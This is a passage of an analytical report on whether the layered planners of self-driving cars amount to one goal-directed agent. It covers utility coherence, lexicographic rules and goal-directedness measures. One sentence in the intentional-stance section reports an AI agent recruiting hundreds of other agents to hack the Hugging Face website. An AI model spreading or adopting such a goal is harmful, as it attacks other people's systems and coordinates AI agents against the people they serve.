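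### When every part is optimal but the whole is not

Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* has two terms for what happens without those values. The paper describes a method for learning a large task as a tree of subtasks. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of any policy that fits the tree. It is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. The tree may rule out the best possible policy, so even a hierarchically optimal one can fall short of it.

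Dietterich illustrates the difference with a robot that starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. It loses one point for each move. The first subtask is to leave the left room by either of two doors, and the second is to reach the goal, which is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower. A robot three moves from the lower door and four from the upper one takes the lower door, because the first subtask only rewards leaving quickly. This policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal, because the whole journey takes 3 + 6 = 9 moves, while going through the upper door would take 4 + 2 = 6.

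If the programmer gives the two doors their true values of −2 and −6, the first subtask compares 6 with 9 and the robot takes the upper door. This makes the whole policy optimal, as long as the robot can use all its basic moves within the subtask. But the programmer has to know those values. An earlier method by Dean and Lin starts with guesses and corrects them by solving the whole hierarchy repeatedly, which may be no faster than solving the undivided problem.

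Programmers accept recursive optimality because it lets them solve a subtask once and reuse the solution anywhere. A motion optimiser has the same advantage. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a designer can recover hierarchical optimality for only selected subtasks by giving them the relevant facts about the wider situation. For a car near an exit, the relevant fact is how much worse the route becomes if the car misses it.

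Badly chosen subtasks can also keep the robot from ever reaching the goal. Dietterich supposes that the robot can also move west, and that the second subtask ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room. From most positions a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back through it, then re-enters the room to complete the first subtask. It repeats this forever, even though it completes every subtask by the shortest path.

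The layers of a driving stack may also penalise different things, such as driving time in one and jerk in another, whereas Dietterich's subtasks all share the same underlying penalty of one point per move. Even perfect optimisation in every layer therefore doesn't guarantee recursive optimality for any shared objective.

### The exit under one objective and under two

In the lorry example, suppose staying in the middle lane has a motion cost of 2 units and changing to the exit lane has a motion cost of 9. Missing the exit adds 60 seconds, which comes to 12 units at the route planner's weight of 0.2 units per second. With one shared objective, staying costs 2 + 12 = 14 and changing costs 9, so the car changes lane. If the optimiser counted only the motion cost, the car would stay in the middle lane.

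In practice the behaviour layer requests the exit lane, and the stack may treat this request as a hard constraint. The car then changes lane, just as it would under the shared objective. The designs come apart if the lorry driver speeds up and changing lane now costs 20:

| Motion cost of changing lane | Shared objective | Motion cost alone | Lane request as a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Changes (9 against 14) | Stays (2 against 9) | Changes |
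| 20 | Stays and misses the exit (14 against 20) | Stays (2 against 20) | Changes |

In the bottom right cell, the car accepts 18 extra units of discomfort to save 60 seconds, but the route planner would accept at most 12 for the same saving.

The lane change would be justified if the car valued a second at 18 / 60 = 0.3 units or more, rather than 0.2. But suppose that earlier in the trip the route planner turned down a short cut with speed bumps, which would have saved 60 seconds and added 15 units of discomfort. That choice requires a second to be worth no more than 15 / 60 = 0.25 units, so no single weighting of time and comfort fits both choices.

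Perhaps the two layers measure discomfort on different scales, and a unit in the motion optimiser should count for only two thirds of a unit in the route planner. That would bring the 18 units down to 12. However, a hard constraint would also make the car change lane if doing so added 200 units of discomfort, or 2,000, as long as some trajectory was feasible. A single utility function could fit all of those choices only if discomfort in the motion optimiser counted for almost nothing, but the optimiser gives up speed for comfort whenever it slows down for a bend.

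The inconsistency made the ride rougher without saving any time. If the car had taken the bumpy short cut and then missed the exit, the trip would have taken exactly as long, with 15 units of extra discomfort instead of 18. Those choices would have been better however the passenger weighs time against comfort.

### What thresholds do to transitivity and independence

Stacks contain many thresholds, like the seven-second gap in the stop-sign program, and these can break two more of the conditions. For example, a behaviour layer might choose the quicker of two plans if their delays differ by more than ten seconds, and the smoother one otherwise.

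| Plan | Delay in seconds | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 16 | 3 |

B beats A because the delays are close and B is smoother. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because 16 seconds is over the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the usual objection to such a cycle, known as the money pump. Someone who trades A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small payment for A has paid to end up where they started. For a car, the equivalent of the payment would be extra lane changes. If the plans used three different lanes and the software compared its current plan with one alternative at a time, the car could keep changing lanes indefinitely.

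Independence can fail when the threshold applies to a probability, because adding the same possible outcome to two plans can reverse the choice between them. Suppose a car rejects any plan with more than a one in a million chance of a crash and picks the fastest of the rest. It rejects a fast plan with a risk of two in a million and picks a slow plan with no risk. If there is also a 60 per cent chance that the road ahead is closed, in which case both plans end in the same safe stop, the fast plan's overall risk falls to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 in a million. That is under the limit, so the car now picks the fast plan.

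### A utility function that fits any behaviour

Someone who still wants a single utility function can answer that these examples describe trips too coarsely. A second lost by missing an exit may not count the same as a second lost by avoiding speed bumps. If outcomes include the whole history of the trip, the utility function can assign the two seconds different values, and the contradiction disappears.

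Any stack of planners can be described as maximising a single utility function, including the one that makes the rough lane change. One such function gives a history one point for every moment at which the car does what its software would make it do, and no points for any other moment, so the car earns the maximum score whatever it does.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction in a debate about whether highly capable AI systems must pursue goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* summarises his argument and notes that others had made the observation before. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, even that of a creature that just twitches, so Shah concluded that fitting a utility function to a system's behaviour doesn't show that the system has a goal. A function like this explains nothing about a car. An engineer must already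 know what the car does in every situation to write the function down, and if a bug made the car stop at every third lamp post, the function would give those stops the highest score too.

Finer descriptions of outcomes are sometimes justified. A passenger may mind a delay from an unexpected change of route more than the same delay on the planned one, and then the two delays are different outcomes. But the claim that a car has one utility function can be tested only if someone decides which features of a trip matter before looking at what the car does. If those features are delay, discomfort and danger, a car could satisfy the claim, but the stack with the hard lane request doesn't.

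AI Impacts accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that coherence considerations still push systems towards goal-directed behaviour. For cars, that push would come from the engineers. If a team noticed its cars giving up comfort for no benefit, it would have a good reason to make the layers trade off comfort at the same rate, even if it had no interest in decision theory.

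### Ranked rules and small risks

Another possible explanation for the rough lane change is that the car ranks its aims instead of weighing them. If the route ranks above comfort, no amount of discomfort can outweigh making the exit. This ranking is called lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The rulebooks on nuTonomy's cars used strict priorities of this kind.

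The economist Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s that a lexicographic order on two continuous quantities has no real-valued utility function. A planner uses such an order if it ranks plans by danger first and compares discomfort only when danger is equal. At each level of danger, a smooth plan must have a higher utility than a rough one, which leaves a gap between their two numbers. The gaps for different levels of danger cannot overlap, because every plan at the lower level outranks every plan at the higher one. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But a continuous scale has more levels of danger than there are fractions, so no utility function can represent this order.

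Computers store a limited number of digits, which gives engineers a way round this. If danger and discomfort are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the software can minimise

1,000 × danger + discomfort

A plan with danger 1 and discomfort 0 scores 1,000, and a plan with danger 0 and discomfort 999 scores 999. One step of danger outweighs any amount of discomfort, so when outcomes are certain, the formula reproduces the ranking exactly.

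*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses this idea to turn a ranked list of driving rules into one reward. The reward for satisfying a rule exceeds the combined rewards for all lower-ranked rules. For three rules, rewards of 4, 2 and 1 would work, since 4 is more than 2 + 1. The paper also gives a smooth version of the reward, so an optimiser can improve a trajectory in small steps without checking every combination of satisfied and broken rules.

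The scores no longer reliably match the ranking once outcomes are uncertain. In the formula with danger and discomfort, a plan with a 1 in 10,000 chance of danger 1 and no discomfort has an expected score of 0.1. A plan with no danger and discomfort 1 scores 1. The formula picks the risky plan because its score is lower, while a strict ranking would pick the safe one. Raising the weight from 1,000 to a million corrects this case, but the formula would still accept a risk of 1 in 10 million. With the three rules, the error can be large. A plan that is certain to satisfy the top rule but breaks the other two earns 4. A plan that has an even chance of breaking the top rule but satisfies the other two earns an average of 2 + 3 = 5, so a planner that used average rewards would choose it over the plan that is certain to satisfy the most important rule.

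A strict ranking of gambles violates continuity, because no chance of the worst outcome is small enough to accept for a lesser gain. Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* shows how to represent such preferences with a list of expected utilities. The agent compares the first entries and looks at the second only if the first are equal. This is stricter than most people want for a car. Driving nearly always carries a little more risk than staying parked, so a car that compared expected harm first would hardly ever consider whether it reaches the station. Engineers who rank safety above arrival therefore need a level of risk below which the car treats plans as equally safe, and such a threshold can violate independence or transitivity.

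*Continuous Lexicographic Preferences* (Knoblauch, 2003) describes a company in which the top executive chooses between two options, and passes the choice to the second in command only if she is indifferent. The second does the same, and so on down the line. Each executive has a utility function. The team may not have a single utility function, but a list of the executives' functions always represents its choices. The route planner and the motion optimiser work much like this when the lane request is a hard constraint. The route planner always ranks taking the exit above missing it, so the optimiser only chooses the smoothest trajectory into the exit lane.

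The chain of executives still oversimplifies the whole stack. A lower layer can block a higher layer's plan, as when the optimiser finds no feasible trajectory and the car misses the exit. Boss's delayed penalty for a blocked junction does not fit the description either, since it was neither a ranking nor a fixed trade-off.

### A committee with vetoes

The lower layers' power to block a plan suggests a different model. Wentworth's LessWrong essay *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain, and a pizza with both toppings to either alone. The agent keeps whichever of pepperoni or mushroom it already has, whereas an indifferent agent would swap back and forth whenever swapping was free.

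A two-member committee that must agree on every change behaves like this. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so each vetoes any swap that would remove its own topping. No utility function over toppings describes the committee, because its preferences are incomplete. A trader still can't exploit it, because it refuses to pay for a swap in either direction and so never pays for a series of swaps that leaves it where it started. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind, with enough members to reproduce the missing comparisons, can represent any set of preferences without cycles.

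A car could work this way if it kept its current plan unless a new one was at least as good on both delay and discomfort. A car that had planned to stay in the middle lane would stay there, because changing lane is less comfortable. One that had planned to take the exit would still take it, because staying in the lane adds a minute. So the same car in the same traffic would take the exit or miss it depending on which plan it had first. The rule would also end the cycle between plans A, B and C, since none is as good as another on both counts.

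In the comments on the essay, a reader asked what the agent chooses when it has neither topping. Wentworth replied that the preferences don't determine this choice, which depends on the system's internal structure. This is a serious gap for cars, since the software needs a first plan before any subagent can block changes to it. Another reader objected that the argument depends mostly on the unanimity requirement and little on the subagents themselves, and Wentworth agreed. The essay also leaves out uncertainty and describes the extension to gambles as an open problem, so it doesn't replace the full von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

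*Why Not Subagents?*, a later post, revisits the argument and its main example, a financial market whose traders each maximise utility although the market does not. Critics have pointed out that a committee can avoid every sure loss and still miss sure gains. Suppose the comfort member vetoes a lane change that would add 7 units of discomfort and save 60 seconds. At the next junction, the route member refuses to drop a rough manoeuvre that adds 20 units and saves 10 seconds. If each gave way once, the trip would be 50 seconds shorter and 13 units smoother, so both would gain. Members who could make such deals would come to act more like a single agent.

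The layers of a stack can't negotiate trade-offs with each other, but engineers can set the trade-offs in advance by putting the layers' objectives on a common scale. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives the form the combined objective must take. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) states the theorem for a group and its members. If they all maximise expected utility, and the group respects any preference the members share, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

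Most modular stacks are best described as delegation. A higher layer sets a task without specifying how much it is worth, a lower layer finds the best way to do it by its own measure, and some components can reject the plan. This produces something close to a ranking between layers and ordinary trade-offs within them. The car can drive sensibly nearly all the time because the layers conflict only when a task turns out to be much harder than the higher layer allowed for. Most of these stacks don't contain a committee in Wentworth's sense, because his members all judge the same outcomes, whereas a route planner scores roads and a motion optimiser scores trajectories. A validator can veto a plan, but it tests the plan against fixed limits and doesn't compare it with the current one.

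### One cost for manoeuvres and motion

Some designers have tried to remove this disagreement. Ilievski and colleagues describe planners that generate many exact paths before choosing a manoeuvre based on the paths' costs, but this takes more computation.

Sadat, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles*, trace the problem to the objectives. Different teams usually develop the two planners, which don't share a cost function, so a change to one can upset the careful tuning of the other. In their design, which they developed at Uber, both planners minimise

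f = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_nc_n

Each c measures one aspect of a plan, such as distance from obstacles, jerk or progress, and each w is a weight learned from human driving. The behaviour planner generates rough ten-second trajectories for staying in the lane or changing to the left or right lane, and picks the one with the lowest f. The trajectory planner then refines that trajectory by minimising the same f with the same weights. In tests on recorded driving, the planner came closer to human driving and did better on safety measures than versions without joint learning.

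This is a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi's theorem requires, and it makes the car much more like an agent with one utility function. The sum also handles some gambles correctly. The software predicts several possible movements for each road user, with probabilities, and averages the collision penalty over them. A collision therefore counts for more as it becomes more likely, with no threshold.

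The route enters f as a penalty for the number of lane changes the car still needs to get back onto its route. In the lorry example, the middle lane is one change away from the exit lane. If each lane change adds 12 units, staying has a total penalty of 2 + 12 = 14 and changing has a total of 9, as under the shared objective. But the penalty is the same at every exit. If missing a different exit added only 10 seconds, worth 2 units, staying would be best, at 4 against 9, but the planner would compare 14 with 9 and change lane. If missing it added half an hour, worth 360 units, and changing lane had a penalty of 20, the planner would compare 14 with 20 and drive past the exit. The planner uses one objective for the manoeuvre and the motion, but it doesn't have the exact value of what happens beyond its planning horizon.

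Sadat and colleagues include a term that penalises a trajectory for ending at a speed that would require uncomfortable braking for an upcoming turn or stop sign. This keeps the car from creating problems just after the ten-second trajectory ends, but the term doesn't account for how long the rest of the trip will take.

*Integrated Decision and Control* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) joins the layers at a different point, using the same formula to choose a path and to control the car. An upper layer draws several candidate paths from the road layout and traffic rules, ignoring other vehicles, and assigns each an expected speed. A lower layer then solves an optimal control problem for each path. It minimises the squared difference between the car's motion and the path, plus the effort of steering and accelerating, while keeping a safe distance from vehicles and road edges and stopping at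 red lights. The car follows the path with the lowest cost.

Solving all these problems while the car is driving would take too long, so Guan and colleagues trained two neural networks beforehand. One estimates the lowest cost for each path, and the other outputs the steering and acceleration. This made the online calculation about ten times faster than with the methods they compared it to. They also tested the system on a real road.

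The single formula measures how closely the car can follow a path, which is little guide to whether the path is worth following. If there is a slow lorry in the exit lane, the path into that lane will be hard to follow at the expected speed, and the path straight ahead will be easy. The car drives past the exit if the upper layer supplies both paths, but if every path supplied leads to the exit, the car takes it or waits until it can. Whether the passenger arrives therefore depends on which paths the upper layer supplies, because neither the tracking cost nor the safety constraints include a value for arriving.

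## Tests of goal-directedness applied to the layers and to the whole car

A car whose choices fit no single utility function can still drive to the station reliably enough for people to call the station its goal. Philosophers and AI researchers have devised tests of goal-directedness that tolerate mistakes and inconsistent preferences. The papers that define these tests apply them to examples such as mice, stones and thermostats. Every verdict on a driving stack below is this report's own application of their definitions.

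### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, an observer predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. In the design stance, the observer assumes that each part does what its designer intended. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires. Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

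*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are more useful. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A Go-playing network is much easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its long list of numerical weights, even if it picks each move without searching ahead.

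The route planner suits the intentional stance well. An observer who knows the map and the edge weights can predict its output by assuming that it wants the lowest-weight route to the station, without knowing which search algorithm it runs. The stored map serves as its beliefs, so the observer can also predict its mistakes, such as a route down a closed road that is still on the map.

Treating the motion optimiser as if it wants something also helps predict what the car will do, but the desire is different. Assuming that it wants to reach the station soon leads to the wrong prediction that the car will overtake the tractor, whereas assuming that it wants a low value of its cost function over the next eight seconds correctly predicts that the car will stay behind. The feedback controller is a borderline case, like the thermostat. Describing it as wanting to match the reference speed predicts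 that the car will speed up when it is too slow, but the controller's formula is just as short and also gives the exact acceleration.

Assuming that the whole car "wants to get to the station" lets a passenger who knows nothing about the software predict roughly where it will be in ten minutes, but it predicts the next ten seconds poorly. The assumption also failed in the San Francisco power cut, when some robotaxis waited at junctions where the traffic lights were out. An observer could account for this by saying that the cars also wanted confirmation, but each added desire makes the explanation longer and less useful.

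*Math for AI safety* (2026) argues that the intentional stance is increasingly useful for predicting AI agents, and that people don't always supply the goal. This answers a common objection that software can't have goals because the goal belongs to the human operator. In July 2026, an AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and they adopted it. Dispatching software can likewise give an empty robotaxi its destination, although people wrote the software's rules.

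Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function is weaker here, because an attributed goal has to predict better than a mechanical description does. But more than one goal can meet this standard. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. A passenger may predict the car best by assuming that it wants to reach the station, and a pedestrian by assuming that it wants to avoid hitting people. Dennett's approach gives no reason to call only one of these the car's real goal.

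### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a system that we describe directly by a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent is one that we describe by the function it optimises. Their observer begins with even odds and applies Bayes' rule to what the system does:

P(agent | actions) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. D is the probability of the same actions if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

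They tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with four coloured balloons. Under the device rules, each move depended on the type of cell in front and the previous move. The agents headed for one of the balloons by a shortest path, with some chance of a mistake at each step. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of G and D, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
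|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of about 6.9 favours the agent by roughly 940 to 1. The change of balloons counts as agent-like only because the model allows for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, the agent score is 92.1, worse than the device score. A model of driving needs the same allowance, for example when an emergency route to the road shoulder temporarily replaces the passenger's route.

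Suppose a car passes 12 junctions, each with three exits, and always takes the exit on the fastest route to the station. If the car might be going to any of 1,000 places, and only the station fits all 12 turns, then G is 1 in 1,000. If a device rule is equally likely to assign any of the three exits to each new junction, D is 1 in 3¹², or 1 in 531,441. The evidence favours an agent by about 531 to 1. Six turns would not have been enough to decide, since 3⁶ is only 729.

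But if the observer can also see the route message inside the car, the rule "turn wherever the list of lanes indicates" predicts every turn, so the car without its route planner looks like a device. The route planner itself still looks like an agent, because "find the lowest total weight" describes it in one line. In a town with 1,000 junctions, a rule that listed its answers would need 999,000 routes, one for each pair of start and destination.

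The motion optimiser counts as an agent if the observer's list of possible goals includes its cost function. If the list contains only places, as it did for the balloons, a car that follows the centre of its lane may look much like the triangle that follows walls. The controller counts as a device because its formula predicts each acceleration exactly, while the goal of matching a speed does not specify how hard to correct.

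These verdicts depend on the observer's starting assumptions. Orseau and colleagues also consider an observer who gives some probability to every possible computer program. This observer can describe any agent as a device that runs an optimising program, so the device description is never much longer than the agent description. Counting a program's running time as well as its length reduces this problem. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is a subjective probability.

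Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make a different criticism in *Discovering Agents*, which is that the method considers only what a system actually does. If Apollo's recorded-path planner were given the fastest route to the station, a shuttle replaying it would make the same 12 turns and get the same odds of 531 to 1, even though it would also make those turns if the passenger wanted to go to the hospital.

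### Adapting to a different world

Kenton and colleagues instead ask whether a system would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, if those actions began to have different effects. If it would, they count it as an agent.

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares on an icy floor and chooses to go left or right. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 per cent of the time, and going left gets it 30 per cent of the time. If an experimenter lowers the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, and the mouse can learn this, it starts going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

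The formal version pairs each variable with a mechanism that determines how the variable depends on the others. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, and the mechanism for its position includes how slippery the ice is. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the decision rule changes. The experimenter then cuts some of the links between variables to distinguish ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that position mattered only as a means.

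Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it would keep switching on a heater that had started to cool the room. The simple speed controller fails in the same way. Suppose a wiring fault reverses the effect of the throttle and brake commands. At 14.4 metres per second, with a reference speed of 15, the controller commands an acceleration of 0.3 metres per second squared, but the car slows down. The error grows, so the controller commands more acceleration and the car slows down faster.

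Whether the motion optimiser passes the test depends on which changes its model of the vehicle takes into account. A car travelling at 15 metres per second stops in about 28 metres if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If ice halves the available braking, it needs about 56 metres. An optimiser whose model includes an updated estimate of grip will start braking earlier, but one with a fixed model will still plan a 28-metre stop, which the car can't make.

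### Whether re-planning counts as a new policy

Suppose a bridge closes for a year and the map company removes it from the map. The route planner now sends cars along the ring road. Its search code hasn't changed, so a programmer might say it has the same policy and a new input.

Kenton and colleagues explain their distinction using repeated trials. A change to a mechanism lasts across all the trials, so a system can adapt to it, while a change to an ordinary variable affects only one trial. If each trip is a trial, the closed bridge is a change to a mechanism. On every later trip, the planner chooses different routes between the same places, so its policy has changed. A missed exit affects only one trip. If the planner computes a new route from the car's new position, it applies the same policy to a new input.

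The test gives the opposite result for the bridge closure if the modeller treats the map as something the planner observes. The policy is then a rule for choosing a route from the start, destination and map, and the closure doesn't change that rule. The first description fits the purpose of the test better, because closing the bridge changes where the bridge road leads, and the planner's choices change for that reason. Under the first description, the planner passes the test for any change that reaches the map, but in Autoware it fails for a crash that closes a road during the trip.

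On the LessWrong page *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objects that an agent that can plan explicitly can change its policy after a single event, so a model shouldn't assume that policies stay fixed within a trial. Another commenter doubts that there is an objective answer to what counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors agrees that the method needs a division between mechanisms and ordinary variables, but says that repeated trials provide a natural one.

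### Whether the engineers belong to the system

Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it, because the designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. They treat a network trained by reinforcement learning similarly, because the training process adapts to a different environment, while the finished network generally doesn't.

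By the same reasoning, a speed controller is part of an agent if we include the engineers who would notice the wiring fault and fix it. Waymo, for example, changed its confirmation checks after the San Francisco power cut because requests for confirmation had begun to cause long delays. The company and its cars together changed their policy, whether or not any single car could have done so that night.

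Engineers count as part of the system if we are asking who would correct a badly driving fleet over several months, but not if a pedestrian wants to know how the car will respond to ice this evening. Including them also makes the test much less selective. Kenton and colleagues show that even a thermometer can be modelled as a decision aimed at correct readings, because its makers would have built it differently for another temperature scale. If every well-designed part passes the test, we learn about the designers' purpose but little about how the layers differ.

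In the LessWrong discussion, a co-author says that a spinal reflex gets its agency from evolution, just as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. They contrast both with "proper agents", such as humans, which can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. By that standard, a route planner with a live map is a proper agent with respect to road closures, because it can adapt to them, but a controller with fixed settings is not one with respect to reversed pedals.

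The paper also models a kind of learning system in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the reward each action will bring. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different objectives, and the actor responds to changes in the world only through the critic's estimates. A coarser model contains one agent. In a driving stack, the motion optimiser similarly responds to a closed bridge only through the path or lane request it receives. A detailed model of the stack could therefore contain several agents, while a model with variables only for where the car drives and when it arrives could contain one.

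The theorem behind the method guarantees a correct result only under certain assumptions, including that agents always maximise expected utility. A car that follows a tractor for miles doesn't do so throughout its trip if its goal is to minimise delay, so the guarantee doesn't cover a claim that the whole car is one agent with that goal.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea and give it a numerical scale. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function. For a Markov decision process, the formula amounts to

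MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here s is the situation, d is the option the system chooses, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The term log(1/n) is the score of a purely random guess.

The prediction π_β is the soft-optimal policy:

π_β(d | s) = e^(βQ(s,d)) / Σ e^(βQ(s,d′))

The denominator sums over every option d′. For a single decision, Q is the option's expected utility. If more decisions follow, Q also includes a value for them, assuming the system makes them by the same rule. When β is 0, all options are equally likely. As β rises, the policy puts more probability on better options, and in the limit it always picks the best one. MacDermott and colleagues use this form because it is the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility, so it assumes as little as possible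 about the system beyond how well it does.

Suppose a planner must choose between route A, with a cost of 120 units, and route B, with a cost of 132. If it always takes A, the best prediction gives A a probability of 1, and the score is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit.

If the planner takes A nine times in ten, the best prediction gives A a probability of 0.9, which requires β = ln 9 / 12, or about 0.18. The score is then

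0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 1 ≈ 0.53 bits

A planner that takes each route half the time scores 0. Doubling all the costs would halve β but leave the scores the same. In the paper's example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 using natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits.

A planner that always took route B would also score 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving a negative score to systems that do worse than chance. Suppose the car behind the tractor can overtake or stay behind, and the utility is prompt arrival. Without the negative sign, a car that always stays behind gets the same score as one that always overtakes.

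A system can score highly without comparing options. When the reference acceleration is zero, the simple speed controller commands half the speed error e, which is the acceleration a that minimises (e − a)² + a². This function penalises the error left after one second plus the effort of correcting it. If we round the possible accelerations to a finite list, as the measure requires, the controller gets the maximum score for this utility function even though it only multiplies two numbers.

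Scores for different components aren't directly comparable either, because the maximum score grows with the number of options. The maximum is 1 bit for a choice between two routes and about 16.8 bits for a choice among the EM planner's 117,649 rough paths. The EM planner also makes such a choice several times a second. The motion optimiser could therefore score far higher than the route planner without containing the destination.

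MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30 per cent chance of blowing it one square closer to the cliff. In the first experiment, they made a policy increasingly random. Its score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 when it acted at random 10 per cent of the time to 0.2 at 50 per cent, and to almost zero at 90 per cent.

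In the second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and used the best policy for each size. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8 as the goal grew to three squares, then rose slightly to 18.9 at four. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the policy. The score for that function stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this well. Similarly, a car that may stop anywhere along 40 metres of kerb but always takes the first free space would seem to have a more precise goal than the one it received.

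### Naming the decisions and the utility

A MEG score can change from zero to its maximum depending on which variables the utility function includes. Suppose passengers ask for four places equally often and the car always goes where they ask. If the utility function depends only on where the car ends up, no such function predicts the trips better than chance, so the score is 0. If it also depends on the request, it can assign 1 when the destination matches the request and 0 otherwise, and the score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about any agent that takes instructions.

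The route planner's score can change as much. The planner takes route B when the exit road has a 15-unit toll and route A when it doesn't. If the toll applies on half of all days, the planner takes the faster route half the time. Its score is then 0 if the utility is driving time alone, but 1 bit if it is the planner's total cost.

The result is also trivial if the utility function may depend on the decision variables, which are the system's own actions. Every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, because some function rewards exactly those actions. This is why MacDermott and colleagues usually define utility over effects on the world, but different effects can still be hard to tell apart. Suppose the car's manoeuvres before the exit affect whether it arrives at the station only through the lane it ends up in. One of their theorems then implies that the car is at least as goal-directed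 towards being in that lane as towards arriving. So if the destination is fixed, we can't tell from the lane change whether the car was pursuing the station or just the exit lane.

Some goals can't be expressed as a score for individual steps. Abel and Ho describe a theorem that every finite environment of a standard type has some division of policies into good and bad that no such score can express. For example, a company might want its cars to pass through two toll plazas using either the left booth at both or the right booth at both. Separate scores for each booth can't rank both of these policies above the two mixed ones. The company could solve this by adding a variable that records the first choice.

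### Critics and later measures

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, so a random walk does as well as any other strategy. MEG is zero here because the mouse can't affect the utility. A car on an island with a single road from the ferry to the station would also score zero for its choice of route, however sophisticated its planner is. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score may only mean a lack of evidence.

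Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can generally distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it, and this point is harder to answer. A car's goal might be the station, the taxi bay, or any legal space within 20 metres of the requested point. In Autoware, engineers can settle this by reading the goal pose and the settings for moving it, but an observer in the street would have to watch many arrivals.

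They also argue that the measure doesn't work well when several agents respond to one another. If a lorry driver closes a gap because the car has started to move over, the driver isn't a fixed part of the environment. A model that treats both the driver and the car as agents quickly becomes too difficult to compute.

Looking inside a system doesn't always reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify the task from a network's weights. It did no better than chance. But they used only simple networks and raw weights, so other methods might work. The problem is also much smaller for a modular stack, where the route message has a labelled field for the destination.

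Rajcic and Søgaard suggest watching how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations instead. They accept that the existing measures may still be useful as practical tools, provided that researchers state their modelling assumptions.

A later measure is meant to separate having a goal from being able to achieve it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. The score runs from 0, for doing no better than chance, to 1, for doing as well as the agent can. Suppose a car would get into the exit lane 30 per cent of the time by choosing lanes at random, could do so 90 per cent of the time with its sensors and planner, and actually does so 75 per cent of the time. On a linear scale, its score is (75 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 0.75. For a driving stack, it is hard to decide whether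 an eight-second planning horizon is a limit on the car's capabilities or a failure to use them.

### Why the verdicts differ

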